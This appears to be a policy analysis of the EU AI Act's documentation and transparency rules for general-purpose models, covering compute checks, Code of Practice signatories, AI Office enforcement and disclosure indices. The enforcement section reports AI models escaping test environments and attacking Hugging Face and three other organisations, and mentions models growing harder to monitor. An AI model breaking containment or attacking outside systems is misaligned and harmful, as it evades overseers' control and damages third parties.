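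These requirements are much better than just requiring a section headed "risk assessment". If a provider argues that its model is safe because it can't complete a multi-stage cyberattack, one successful attack in a later test undermines the argument. The random samples let an examiner see whether the model failed at the task or the test software crashed. But five samples can't establish that a dangerous behaviour is rare, because a model that misbehaves in 5% of cases has a 77% chance of showing no misbehaviour in five random samples.

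| Instrument | Outsiders can check | Only the AI Office can check | Nobody can check without the developer's systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Documentation Form | Licence, release date, use policy; parameter count if the weights are public | Whether the figures for data, compute, hardware and energy agree | Whether the data filters ran as described |
| Training summary | Crawlers and dates, against server logs | Whether the summary agrees with the Form | Whether the list of domains is complete |
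| Model report | Published benchmark results, if the model is available to query | Whether the samples and external evaluations support the conclusions | Whether the developer left out unfavourable tests |

The AI Office can get some of that deeper access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation in force since August 10, 2026 covers how providers must give the Commission's evaluators access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

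### Checking a compute figure

The numbers in the Form allow a useful consistency check. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

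C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

which is 63% of the 10^25 threshold.

In one example from the Commission's guidelines, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The formula gives the same figure (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion). Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip hours on Nvidia H100s produced 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which means the chips ran at about half their maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the model with 70 billion parameters would need about 149,000 chip days.

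Suppose a provider reports using 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train a model, but only 50,000 H100 days. Even at full speed, the chips could have done only 4.3 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the provider used faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the AI Office should ask which.

Smaller mismatches are much weaker evidence. Meta reported using 6.4 million chip hours, or about 267,000 chip days, to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 80% more than expected from the Commission's example, because Meta's chips ran further below their maximum speed.

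A large mismatch can also occur without any misreporting. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the parameters in use and 6.0 × 10^25 for the total. The Form requires the total, and an examiner who used it would overestimate compute eighteenfold and wrongly place the model above the threshold. A mismatch can also arise because the Form records the size of the dataset but not how many times it was repeated in training.

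The formula can also leave out compute that counts towards the threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the provider discarded. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model used a 200-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best trillion for training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold. A provider that counted only the tokens it kept would get 6.7 × 10^24 and conclude that it was well below the threshold.

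The figures on a form can agree with each other and still be false, because a provider can calculate one false number from another. Suppose a provider trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 27 trillion tokens, which takes 1.13 × 10^25 operations, but reported 20 trillion tokens and 8.4 × 10^24 operations. Even with an honest count of chip days, the reported operations would imply that the hardware ran at about 37% of its maximum speed, which is unremarkable. A provider can be fined for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request, but the examiner would need the training logs to detect these false figures.

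### Signatories and refusals

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, saying in 2025 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

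Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. The European Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count that in their favour when setting a fine. But signing doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

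Meta's objection that the Code creates uncertainty has some basis, since the Code calls for details that aren't in the Act, such as the five random samples. But without the Code, Meta would have to persuade the AI Office that some other evidence is adequate, with no agreed text to point to. Refusing the Code may therefore leave a company with more uncertainty than signing it would.

### Enforcement since August 2026

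The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines, with the same general maximum as for high-risk systems.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, a Commission spokesman told Borak for *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal enquiries, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de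 détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming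 harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model or fined any provider by then.

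Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they go on sale. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from development as well as sale and use. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the models that escaped, or the models they were versions of, were already on sale in the EU.

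No public evidence suggests that anyone discovered the escapes by reading a documentation file. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The Form has no field for the security of test environments, so even a complete and accurate one would not have warned the AI Office. A good model report might have, since the Code covers both security and loss of control.

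### Disclosure scores and discovered faults

The best-known measure of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses its data sources, its compute or how people use its model. Some companies supply the information themselves, and the researchers look for the rest in public documents. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

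The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so growing secrecy may not account for all of the 18-point drop. But the addition of new companies doesn't explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 or Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about training data, compute and the effects of their models after release. The EU's Form covers training data and compute, but mostly for officials, so complying with it won't necessarily raise these scores. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was also vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter. His role gave the drafters relevant experience, but it also means the index isn't an entirely independent check on their work.

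The index in effect checks whether developers have published each item on a long list. A developer gets a point for publishing a compute figure even if the figure is wrong by a factor of three. A high score therefore can't show that disclosure uncovered a fault.

The public dataset LAION-5B contained links to more than five billion images, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it and found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, about 1,000 of which outside organisations confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the next year. Thiel could find the images only because LAION had published the links. A training summary that followed the AI Act's template would have named the dataset and so shown which models were affected,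 but if the collection had been private, the summary would have given Thiel nothing to search.

The evidence so far on training-data summaries covers whether developers published them and how detailed they are. Euractiv found that many developers had published only basic information or none. The AI Office could detect a missing summary without technical work, and it did follow up. No published study appears to have compared the summaries with developers' training data, or the confidential model reports with the models they describe.

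### Trade secrets and security

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that competitors could use the information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Competitors can work out how efficiently a company trains from the numbers of parameters, tokens and chip days, and a detailed list of data sources could save them months of work. The Act largely addresses this objection by having developers give the precise figures only to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. DeepSeek and Meta have also published such figures for some of their models, so disclosing them doesn't obviously do a company serious harm.

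The argument is weaker for the public summary of training content. Copyright holders could use a list of sources in court, which gives developers a second reason to keep it vague. But the summary is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so that risk can't justify leaving it blank. The template already protects the developer's recipe, because it asks for domains instead of individual pages and doesn't require the proportions in which the developer mixed its data.

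Security is a better reason to keep model reports secret. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack, and which safeguards they couldn't get past, would help an attacker. Even an official archive of such reports would be an attractive target. Developers can reasonably ask the AI Office to read the most sensitive parts on their premises, and publish only the result and the general method.

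But because of confidentiality, almost no one except the AI Office can find a false claim. In an open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. For compute, it could start by comparing the Form with cloud invoices and electricity records, which are harder to falsify because other companies hold copies. For evaluations, it would have to rerun some of the tests on the model that customers use.
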